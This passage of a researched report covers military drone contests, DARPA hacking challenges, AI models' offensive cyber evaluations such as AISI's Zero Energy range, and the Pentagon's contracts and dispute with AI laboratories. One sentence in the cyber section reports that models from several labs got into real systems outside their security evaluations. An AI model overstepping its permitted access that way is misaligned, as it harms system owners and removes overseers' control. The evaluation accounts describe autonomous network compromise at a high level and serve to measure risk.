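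The next administration created the Drone Dominance Program. Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it originated in an executive order by President Trump on June 6, 2025, followed by a memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on July 10. The program started in December 2025, with $1.1 billion and a goal of more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that Travis Metz, who leads the program, said its pace felt "insanely slow" to entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards. Metz justified the program's size by pointing to Ukraine, which he expected to build five or six million similar drones in 2026.

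Part of the Army began seeking cheap drones before the president acted or the contests began. In April 2025 it asked industry for production-ready, expendable FPV drones. That July it asked again, this time for drones costing under $2,000 each, with up to 10,000 to be delivered in a year. Neros, a California company founded in 2023, won the resulting contract, worth up to $500 million over five years (Smith, 2026, *Neros Awarded $500M Army IDIQ for Archer Attritable Drones*). Neros also competes in Drone Dominance, but it won the Army contract separately.

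Officials decided to buy small drones in very large numbers before anyone flew in a Drone Dominance contest. The target for the second purchase also predated the Pentagon's June announcement. On March 6, 2026, the day the first contest's results came out, DroneXL (2026) was already reporting 50,000 to 60,000 drones for the next round, so the first contest probably didn't determine that number.

### How a Gauntlet works

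Before each Gauntlet, the Pentagon publishes quantities and prices, and companies compete for shares of the order. No military service has to approve a requirement first, and the drones are legally prototypes, so the purchases bypass the usual path to a program of record.

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official rules for the second round, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. Companies could enter a long-range mission, with targets 5 to 20 kilometers away, a close-quarters mission inside buildings, trenches and tunnels, or both. A paper application was followed by a qualifying event in June at Camp Grayling, Michigan, where companies supplied the pilots and paid for the flights. According to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 49 companies brought 79 different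 systems, and each company had 20 drones to use up. Long-range drones had to fly at least 10 kilometers. Close-quarters drones had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room despite city-like radio interference.

Companies that did well received an order for 120 drones. They had to deliver all of them two weeks before the final or leave the contest without payment. This rule was meant to exclude companies that had a good prototype but no factory. Only military operators flew the drones in the final, after about three days of training from the manufacturers, and the companies did not fully know the scenarios beforehand.

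The judges considered how the drones performed, what the operators thought of them, and whether each company could build them in quantity without forbidden foreign parts. The program posts the ranking on a public leaderboard but, under the second-round rules, doesn't disclose how it is calculated. In each mission, first place earned an order for 8,000 drones, second place 7,000, and so on down to 4,000 for fifth. The Pentagon would pay $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, plus $3,250 for each munition. It could cut the price by 20 percent for drones that took more than five months to deliver, and cancel anything still undelivered after eight.

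The rankings determined the size of the orders. Neros finished first at close quarters and third at long range, which should have earned it orders for 8,000 and 6,000 drones. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports that it received an order for exactly 14,000. Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-range mission and an order for 8,000.

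### The first two rounds

| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | February–March 2026, Fort Benning, Georgia | Late summer 2026, Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Competitors | About 25 companies | 19 companies with 23 platforms |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operators' training | Two hours | Three or four days planned |
| Targets | Stationary | Moving targets added, under the plan |
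| Deliberate jamming | None | Continuous, under the plan |
| Long-distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 platforms reached 15 km |
| Planned purchase | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall, clearly won the first round with 99.3 points out of 100. Its drone trails a fiber-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable also helped in a test nobody had planned. Zoldi relates that the Georgia pines weakened the other drones' radio links.

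Scores further down the leaderboard are harder to trust. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* notes that six of the 11 companies with orders scored between 70 and 73. The 25 companies made about 800 flights, or some 32 each, spread over several missions, with different soldiers and changing weather. Differences of a point or two could easily be luck, yet orders within this group ranged from 1,600 to 2,000 drones. The organizers called the leaderboard "a snapshot" and said it was not a statement about the best drones in America, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026). They also collected unusually direct evidence by asking the operators whether they would take each drone to battle. Metz said the answers correlated with all the other data.

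Officials presented the second round's long-distance results as a sign of how much the industry had improved, and Harper quotes their comparison with the first round. Some of the improvement must be real, since the second final was meant to be much harder. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the rules changed. In the first round, each drone had to attempt both long flights and urban attacks. In the second, companies could enter a drone built only for distance, and the June qualifier eliminated any long-range drone that couldn't fly 10 kilometers, so every long-range finalist had already passed the test that three-quarters of the drones failed in Georgia.

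The rankings changed a lot in six months. Skycutter dropped to fourth at long range and didn't place at close quarters. Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND Reality and Vector all placed in the second round after getting no orders from the first. Perhaps the companies learn quickly, or perhaps the results depend heavily on which missions the organizers choose. Either explanation would be a reason not to buy from the same winner for ten years.

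### How much the drones do by themselves

The Pentagon describes the 200,000 drones it wants as "artificial intelligence-enabled", but a person steers a typical FPV drone for most of its flight. Where manufacturers describe their automation in any detail, a person usually picks the target too. Neros says its winning model can fly itself "to an operator-selected target". The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it over the last stretch, where hills, buildings or jammers are most likely to cut the radio link. One version of Skycutter's drone does the same from up to a kilometer away. Metz said many of the successful attacks in the first round used some form of this terminal guidance.

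Automatic target recognition goes further, because the software itself picks out objects that look like targets. The second-round rules list it among features "of particular interest", along with terminal guidance and the ability to search an area or continue a mission after losing contact with the pilot. The rules also favor letting one person control several drones. A separate Pentagon contest for voice-commanded swarms takes that idea much further.

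Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who speaks for the program on testing, described these features at an industry conference. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that they are not pass-or-fail items. But according to the rules, drones with advanced features are expected to beat ones that need constant steering. The rules put great weight on accuracy, speed, and the operator's mental workload, all while the radio link is under attack. Metz said autonomy and better communications would become "table stakes".

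The scoring therefore rewards autonomy indirectly, by putting drones that depend on a pilot at a disadvantage. A cable is the obvious alternative to autonomy, but the organizers tested fiber-optic drones with and without the cable, which makes onboard software more attractive. Companies that want to move up the leaderboard have a reason to build drones that find their own targets, without any official having to write a requirement for them. Perennial credited its winning system with "precise, autonomous engagement when it counted", which leaves open whether the software or the operator chose the targets.

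### What a range leaves out

Flying conditions at the first Gauntlet were easier than in eastern Ukraine. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the targets were stationary and there was no jamming. The contest was harder than war in one respect, because operators had only two hours to learn each unfamiliar drone. A drone that a tired soldier can use with little training is valuable, and a demonstration with company pilots would not have shown which drones met that standard.

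For the second round, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* described plans for day and night missions under continuous jamming, with the Pentagon's counter-drone task force attacking the drones' radio links and satellite positioning. That is a big improvement, but realistic jamming spills over into civilian airwaves. Burkardt said getting permission from the aviation and communications regulators is slow and that no solution was close. The jamming in Colorado may have covered fewer frequencies, at lower power, than Ukrainian pilots face on an ordinary day.

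The contests also can't test drones in every condition the rules call for, which include rain, wind, heat and darkness. Each contest had only a few weeks on a range, one at the end of a Georgia winter and the other in a Colorado summer. Cold drains batteries, and fog or smoke can defeat a camera and any software that relies on it, as the fighting at Shusha suggested.

The largest difference may be time. Burkardt estimated that drone warfare changes about every 45 days as each side counters the other's latest equipment. A Gauntlet winner has five months to deliver, which is more than three such cycles, so a drone that beat the jammers in September may face different ones by the time a unit receives it. The organizers seem to know this, since in later rounds they want to give companies a lasting test site with jammers and judge them partly on how fast they can change a design while still producing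 it.

### Orders, deliveries and the drones that went to war

Gauntlet 1 led to an announced purchase of 30,000 drones, but the program's own tracker listed only 22,320 on order in late August 2026. The program may have held back the rest to reward fast deliveries, since Neros received a bonus order for 2,000 that month. The 11 companies were supposed to finish within four and a half months, but after more than five they had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60 percent of those on order, and only three companies had completed their orders. Roblin found that the tracker listed all the drones delivered by Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as awaiting inspection, possibly because of faulty components or paperwork.

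The 60,000 drones from the second round are due for delivery in early 2027. The program has also added a round for reusable drones that drop bombs. That round has a $32 million prize for 1,200 drones, with events in October, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition*. Applications for the third round, Gauntlet 3, closed on October 13, according to *Drone Dominance*, a page by NSTXL, the consortium that handles the entries. The documents for Gauntlet 3 include a software safety program for armed drones and a guide to the data that safety reviewers will want. Gauntlet 3 should take place in spring 2027, and the competition should end that fall.

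American forces used new attack drones in combat in 2026, but not ones from a Gauntlet. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) recalls that in December 2025 the military announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East. The squadron flies the LUCAS, a long-range drone that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026, a senator said that the squadron had used it in Iran a few days earlier, the first time the United States had fired such a weapon in combat. This is a clear example of the demonstration effect, since the US military copied a cheap weapon after watching other countries use it for years.

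According to Newsroom America, the total in the magazine's headline includes over 24,000 systems for defense against drones and about 1,300 attack drones, all sent to the Middle East. The video from Ukraine had shown American officers what drones would do to their own troops as well as to an enemy's, and for the Middle East, at least, the Pentagon has bought far more defensive systems than attack drones.

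### The argument over buying through contests

Officials make a good case for the Gauntlets. Burkardt described the old pattern as one competition, one winner and a $20 billion contract for a decade, and said, "I'm not doing that." In a Gauntlet, soldiers try the product before the Pentagon buys thousands, and a company that loses can come back in six months. Metz admits he doesn't know how many small drones the United States would need against a strong opponent, but he says that "zero is short". He also wants soldiers to have the drones first, so that using them forces changes in doctrine and training. Usually a military works out how it will fight and then buys the equipment.

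Contests for pilots serve the same purpose. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions* (2026) reports that officials value them for sharing tactics and finding talent, and that the pilots will fly drones from the program. The manufacturers' results are public, but the organizers will report the pilots' results privately to commanders so that units can fix weaknesses without public embarrassment.

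The most frequent objection is that a contest can't create factories. GovWin's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base* makes this point in its title, and the late deliveries support it. Ukraine and Russia increased production using cheap Chinese parts. American law rules out many of these parts, and the second Gauntlet went further by banning Chinese motors and batteries. Program officials reply that the shortage was part of the plan, because large orders are supposed to persuade companies to build motors and batteries elsewhere. That may well work, but the first orders then pay for industrial capacity as much as for weapons, and the leaderboard is little help in predicting whether they will succeed.

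The contests also do less to lower prices than one might expect, because the Pentagon sets the prices itself and a company can't win by charging less. The first round paid about $5,000 per drone, and the second pays an average of $4,000, not counting the munition. In a separate purchase, the Marine Corps paid Neros about $2,125 each for some 8,000 drones, and Skyfall's drones cost between $300 and $1,500, depending on the version. The comparison is imperfect because the contest price includes ground equipment, spare parts and training, but it suggests that ordinary bulk buying can lower prices at least as well as a public ranking.

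Some companies complain that so few of them win, and others that the program covers only attack drones, not reconnaissance or supply. Metz accepts the second point but says a narrow start makes the demand clearer. A harder problem is that a contest can miss faults. Burkardt said the program was "happy to get the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. That is sensible for a drone that a person steers into a target on a training range, where a failure costs a few thousand dollars, but less so for software that recognizes targets, because the missing 40 percent could include the ability to tell a soldier from a farmer.

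Munitions had to pass a weapons safety review or receive a waiver before the second final. The Drone Dominance Program offered companies help with the review but did not promise approval. This review mostly checks whether a warhead will explode at the wrong moment, while operational testing covers whether the software picks the right target. The Gauntlets are taking over part of that operational testing as the Pentagon cuts its independent testing staff, and the people who run them are also responsible for delivering 200,000 drones.

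## Automated hacking contests and the laboratories' cyber results

Most winners of the first drone Gauntlet delivered late because they had to build thousands of aircraft. A company that wins a software contest has no hardware to manufacture, so a customer can start using its program almost at once. Hacking contests are also unusual because someone who finds a flaw in a program can either repair it or use it to break in. A contest meant to help defenders therefore also shows attackers what has become possible.

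### Mayhem and the weapons testers

On August 4, 2016, seven machines competed in Las Vegas for nearly $4 million in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The final ended what DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) calls a three-year push to automate cyber defense. Each machine had to reverse-engineer software written by the organizers, find the weaknesses hidden in it and fix them without human help, according to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. A machine also scored by proving that a rival's copy was still vulnerable. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records that the final ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

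The contest multiplied scores by availability, meaning how well a machine's programs kept working, so a poor repair could lose more points than the flaw it removed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that a machine called Mayhem had an availability crisis partway through. Mayhem still won the $2 million first prize, finishing about 3 percent ahead of the second machine and less than 11 percent ahead of the last.

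The contest was heavily staged. The programs ran in a stripped-down environment where they could request only seven kinds of service from the operating system, compared with hundreds on an ordinary computer. The organizers had planted the flaws, so there was always something to find. According to DARPA (2016), Mayhem then became the first machine invited to play in DEF CON's Capture the Flag tournament, a contest for human hackers. The tournament's organizers adopted the machine contest's format so that Mayhem could take part. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at times but finished last of 15, which didn't surprise Mike Walker, the DARPA manager who ran the Challenge.

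C4ISRNet (2020) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit nevertheless gave Mayhem's maker, ForAllSecure, a five-year, $45 million contract in April 2020 to test the software in weapon systems. The company had already been testing Mayhem with military users for more than three years, starting within about nine months of the contest. These users included two Air Force cyber units, the Navy command that buys ships, and an Army center for communications and computing.

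Mayhem mainly works by running a program repeatedly with altered inputs and watching for failures. It combines this with an analysis of which inputs would reach each part of the program. It could do this with or without help from the software's developer (Daigle, 2020, *U.S. DoD signs $45 million contract to boost weapons-system software security*), which is useful to a military that depends on contractors' code.

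The Pentagon had reason to buy a machine that had just lost to 14 human teams. Its small group of experts had no automation to help them and far more weapon software than they could examine, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's catalog entry, *ForAllSecure — Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)*. Even a mediocre tester is valuable if it can run continuously on software that nobody would otherwise examine.

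The entry gives this shortage as the reason for the purchase, and the shortage would have existed without the contest. Still, the trials began so soon after the contest that the victory probably helped a small company get the military's attention. The armed forces bought a version of Mayhem, the winning machine, for a job close to the one it had done in the contest, whereas the Army never bought Stanley, the car that won DARPA's 2005 race. The purchase did not cover the most dramatic part of the contest, in which Mayhem defended live programs against opponents without human supervision.

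The arrangement lasted longer than many prototypes do. The military users who took part in the trials stayed on under the contract, whose term ran to April 2025. But at an average of $9 million a year, Mayhem was a specialist's tool and a very small part of the Pentagon's spending on cyber defense.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025, the teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software of the kind that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on, rather than the toy programs used in the first contest. The organizers still planted flaws so that they could keep score. The systems could use large language models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final. Teams earned points for finding a flaw and proving it was real, and earned the most for patching it quickly.

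| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Share of planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The teams patched 68 percent of all the planted flaws and about 80 percent of those they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) at one point mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. DARPA compares that cost with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because the $152 covers running a system but not the two years a team of specialists spent building it.

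The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws. This is better evidence than the main score, because no organizer had arranged for those flaws to be discoverable. (The software's own maintainers found and fixed one of them at the same time.)

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. DARPA and its partner in the contest, a health research agency, added $1.4 million for teams that fitted their tools into software for critical infrastructure. DARPA said it was working with public and private partners to spread the technology, but it named no military buyer in its announcement.

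Contracts would be a poor measure of military use, because a cyber unit in any country could download the published systems without buying anything or telling anyone. Four of the seven teams published their systems on the day of the result, and the other three agreed to do so later.

### Mythos Preview and a limited release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model like those behind public chatbots. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could let people without expertise create sophisticated attacks.

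Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to around 40 organizations, naming only 12 of them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The restriction could only be temporary, because Anthropic itself estimated that comparable tools might be widely available within six to 24 months, The Decoder reports.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was small and weakly defended, so the result showed that a model could carry out a long attack without help, but not that it could beat a careful defender.

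### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defense, reviewed its design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

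On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

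The models had only a goal and a starting computer. They worked out the steps themselves, which included experimenting on the network's defenses and building or repairing tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test conditions that AISI disclosed. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a router setup error gave the models better access than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organizations have.

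Of these conditions, the lack of defenders matters most to a military reader, because an intruder who gets in but sets off an alarm after an hour has usually failed. Leaving out real users and old systems may have made the test harder, since those are often the easiest way in. AISI expected that more money, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The test is good evidence that the models can defeat a well-designed network by themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do it unnoticed.

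OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI judged that its results supported the rating. OpenAI defines that level in two ways. The first requires working attacks on many hardened real-world systems. The second requires a model to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy was a simulation, so it bears mostly on the second definition.

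### Demand for defense

The NCSC responded at once with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, telling organizations that progress in AI had changed their risks. The agency had helped review the network's design, so it was not an outside audience and was unlikely to be surprised by the result. The result was published on December 1, too recently for any effect to show in military budgets.

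The earlier results of 2026 have had more time to influence military plans. The largest documented funding change is at US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's computer network operations. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command requested $5 million for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. Because this almost 28-fold increase came in the year of Mythos, it looks like a demonstration effect.

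Cyber Command's fiscal year 2027 request for AI money probably isn't a response to Anthropic's Mythos, or not mainly. The fiscal year began in October 2026, so with the usual lead time most of the request must have taken shape before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command's first dedicated AI money, in 2026, came after years of preparation in the Pentagon and Congress. The budget documents justify the new request by the need to process large volumes of data, identify malicious activity and respond faster than people can. These are mostly defensive problems, and general progress in AI would explain the interest in them.

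A Cyber Command task force is more plausibly a reaction to the laboratories' results. In May 2026 Politico reported that the group was studying how to run the most advanced commercial models on top-secret networks. The Decoder's account mentions Mythos and similar OpenAI models as background. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander, called the task force a necessity and said AI was becoming essential for detecting threats and deciding which flaws to fix first. Moore had left the command, so his account of its reasons is informed opinion.

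The Army has gone furthest toward replacing people in a defensive role, at least on paper. Its cyber command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such teams normally consist of specialists who find and remove intruders from military networks. The plan is still some way from producing a team that a commander would trust with a live network.

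### Demand for attack

Demand for offensive cyber operations also predates the new models. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon received far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could carry out (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). That shortage gives the military a reason to want automation regardless of what laboratories publish. Because commanders already have operations waiting, developers with a successful result can also find a customer quickly.

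The National Security Agency (NSA) used Anthropic's Mythos model despite its own department's policy, the clearest sign of how badly an agency wanted it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, is part of the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios reported the NSA's use on April 19, 12 days after Anthropic announced the model. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive had met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss government use of Mythos. Sources expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon.

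*US Security Agency Leverages Claude Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (Alger, 2026) also dates the reports of NSA use to within two weeks of the announcement. But the NSA was reportedly in the original group of about 40, so it may have had the model before the public knew of it. In that case, private access rather than the announcement created the agency's interest.

According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA's work with Mythos later extended to planning offensive operations, but it was unclear whether the agency used the model in live ones. Gizmodo, also drawing on Politico, reports that Anthropic had said it was open to offensive use. There is no public information on who most of the organizations in the first group are, what the NSA attacked with the model's help, if anything, or how well it worked. Such operations are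 normally secret, so the lack of information is weak evidence either way.

Officials have been less reserved in speeches. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called models like Mythos a "watershed moment" that would change both offense and defense, according to CyberScoop. Lyons is a relevant official and cited the models directly, though only in a speech at an industry breakfast. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was worried about others weaponizing the models and said that AI companies had a responsibility to protect them from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The two positions are compatible, since a military can want a weapon for itself while trying to keep it from others.

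In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform offensive and defensive cyber operations. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said in a statement quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns. These warnings show that the laboratories' cyber results reached the people who direct cyber operations, though a public warning can also prepare people for spending already planned.

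### How little separates the display from the tool

Robot vehicles took decades to go from public demonstration to purchase, but customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra before the result of AISI's hacking test was public. AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published the result on December 1.

The public version differs from the one AISI tested mainly in having safeguards. A government that obtained a version without them would have essentially the tested system. British intelligence agencies have said they got access to Mythos through AISI, so an intelligence service can get access to a model through the same body that tests it for the public.

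Permission and organization are the slow parts. A model has to run on classified networks before an operator can give it secret information, and somebody has to approve each operation. Cyber Command is trying to make it easy to switch between companies' models, including foreign ones. This would also weaken any single laboratory's power to refuse. But the command's efforts are scattered. One official there told Matishak, "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing." Matishak's other sources wanted the new AI chief, Ronzelle Green, to bring the projects together. In Horowitz's terms, the financial hurdle is very low and the organizational hurdle is moderate.

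Defenders may face more of this delay than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Machines in the 2016 contest faced a similar problem on a smaller scale, since they lost points whenever a repair interfered with a working program. An attacker can let an agent try a hundred things and ignore the failures, but the owner of a hospital network or a missile system has to be sure that an automatic repair won't shut it down.

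Safeguards for the attacking side are less developed. *AI-Cyber Operations* (Bearman, 2026) argues that the United States should lead in this field, but that government and industry first have to create appropriate safeguards. The practical need for them showed in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside their security evaluations, mostly by basic means. Unlike a driverless car that leaves its course but stays on a closed range, these models went from a demonstration into use without anyone deciding that they should.

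## Public chatbots and the Pentagon's contracts with AI laboratories

Few officers watched a hacking contest, but anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT, which OpenAI put online for free on November 30, 2022. Users typed messages to a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. They asked for poems, computer code and office memos, and often got something usable within seconds.

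As a demonstration, ChatGPT was less staged than a race or a simulated dogfight, because the audience chose the tasks. But trying a program at a desk is still an easy test, because a wrong answer does no harm, the user can ask again, and nobody is trying to deceive the software. An officer who asked for a memo could judge that memo, but couldn't tell from it how often the program would invent a fact while summarizing a thousand intelligence reports.

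### Bans, trials and a task force

The Pentagon had used AI to analyze drone video since 2017, in a program called Project Maven, and it opened its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside that office to evaluate generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code. CDAO's announcement described AI as "at the forefront of tech advancements and public discourse". The public discourse that year was largely about chatbots, so CDAO was referring unusually directly to a public demonstration, within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

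In September 2023 the Space Force temporarily barred its personnel from using web-based chatbots for work because it was worried about data security. The Air Force built a substitute called NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, and the Army built one called CamoGPT. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended expanding both so that employees would stop typing sensitive material into commercial services. The ban and the substitutes both suggest that military staff were already using public chatbots, or badly wanted to, before there was a policy on them.

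The task force found many possible uses in offices and in operations. It also found serious weaknesses. The models made things up and had security flaws, nobody could fully explain their answers, and methods for testing them were limited. It concluded that leaders should use the models only for jobs they suited, and that users should understand the models' limits before relying on them where safety was at stake. Even the most advanced trials were short of computing power, and purchasing rules written for hardware caused delays.

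Task Force Lima recommended that the Pentagon run more trials, with testing staff embedded in them, and buy commercial models wherever those were good enough. The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024 and replaced it with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. Radha Plumb, who led the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said the recommendations were concrete enough to start implementing, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. An article posted by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing lists 15 intended uses for the new cell, from command and control to software development.

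By December 2025 the official attitude was nearly the opposite of the Space Force's in 2023. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. A Pentagon poster from that month, shown in a DefenseScoop photograph, announced a new AI tool and highly encouraged employees to use it.

### How the laboratories' rules changed

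Some of the companies had promised to stay out of this work, so they had to change their policies too. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, and Google responded with AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025, it dropped those prohibitions and instead promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change in a blog post, where they described a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead it.

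OpenAI's usage policy had banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company removed "military and warfare" but still told customers not to use its service to "develop or use weapons". It said it wanted to allow national security work such as its cooperation with DARPA on cyber defense. Late that year it announced a partnership with Anduril, the maker of the Fury, to defend against drones.

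Anthropic's rules for military customers were permissive in most respects, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked its language model, Claude, to do.

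These limits were narrower than much of the later publicity suggested. In a June 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know whether Claude had been used in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have violated its limits. Presumably that is because people, not Claude, would have made the final decision.

### Four agreements of up to $200 million

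The Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement in June 2025 (*AI Giants Get $800 Million Defense Department Contracts*). On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses other software to carry out a series of steps instead of just answering a question. Breaking Defense (2025) describes this as an effort to move beyond the chatbot tools that CDAO was already spreading through the department with the Army's help.

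The four agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, the most the government could pay under them. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's. Even at the ceiling, the four would have cost less than the $1.1 billion drone contests. All four agreements were for prototypes, and none made a chatbot a program of record. Anthropic's was to last two years.

Military use began before the agreements. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. ChatGPT's release probably explains the 2023 task force much better than it explains the 2025 contracts, because by 2025 officials had their own trials to go by and the models had improved a great deal.

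### The dispute over two limits

The Pentagon and Anthropic came into conflict while negotiating to expand their business together. In the fall of 2025, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

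Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language for three months while both sides made their case in public. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

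Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access demanded. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater".

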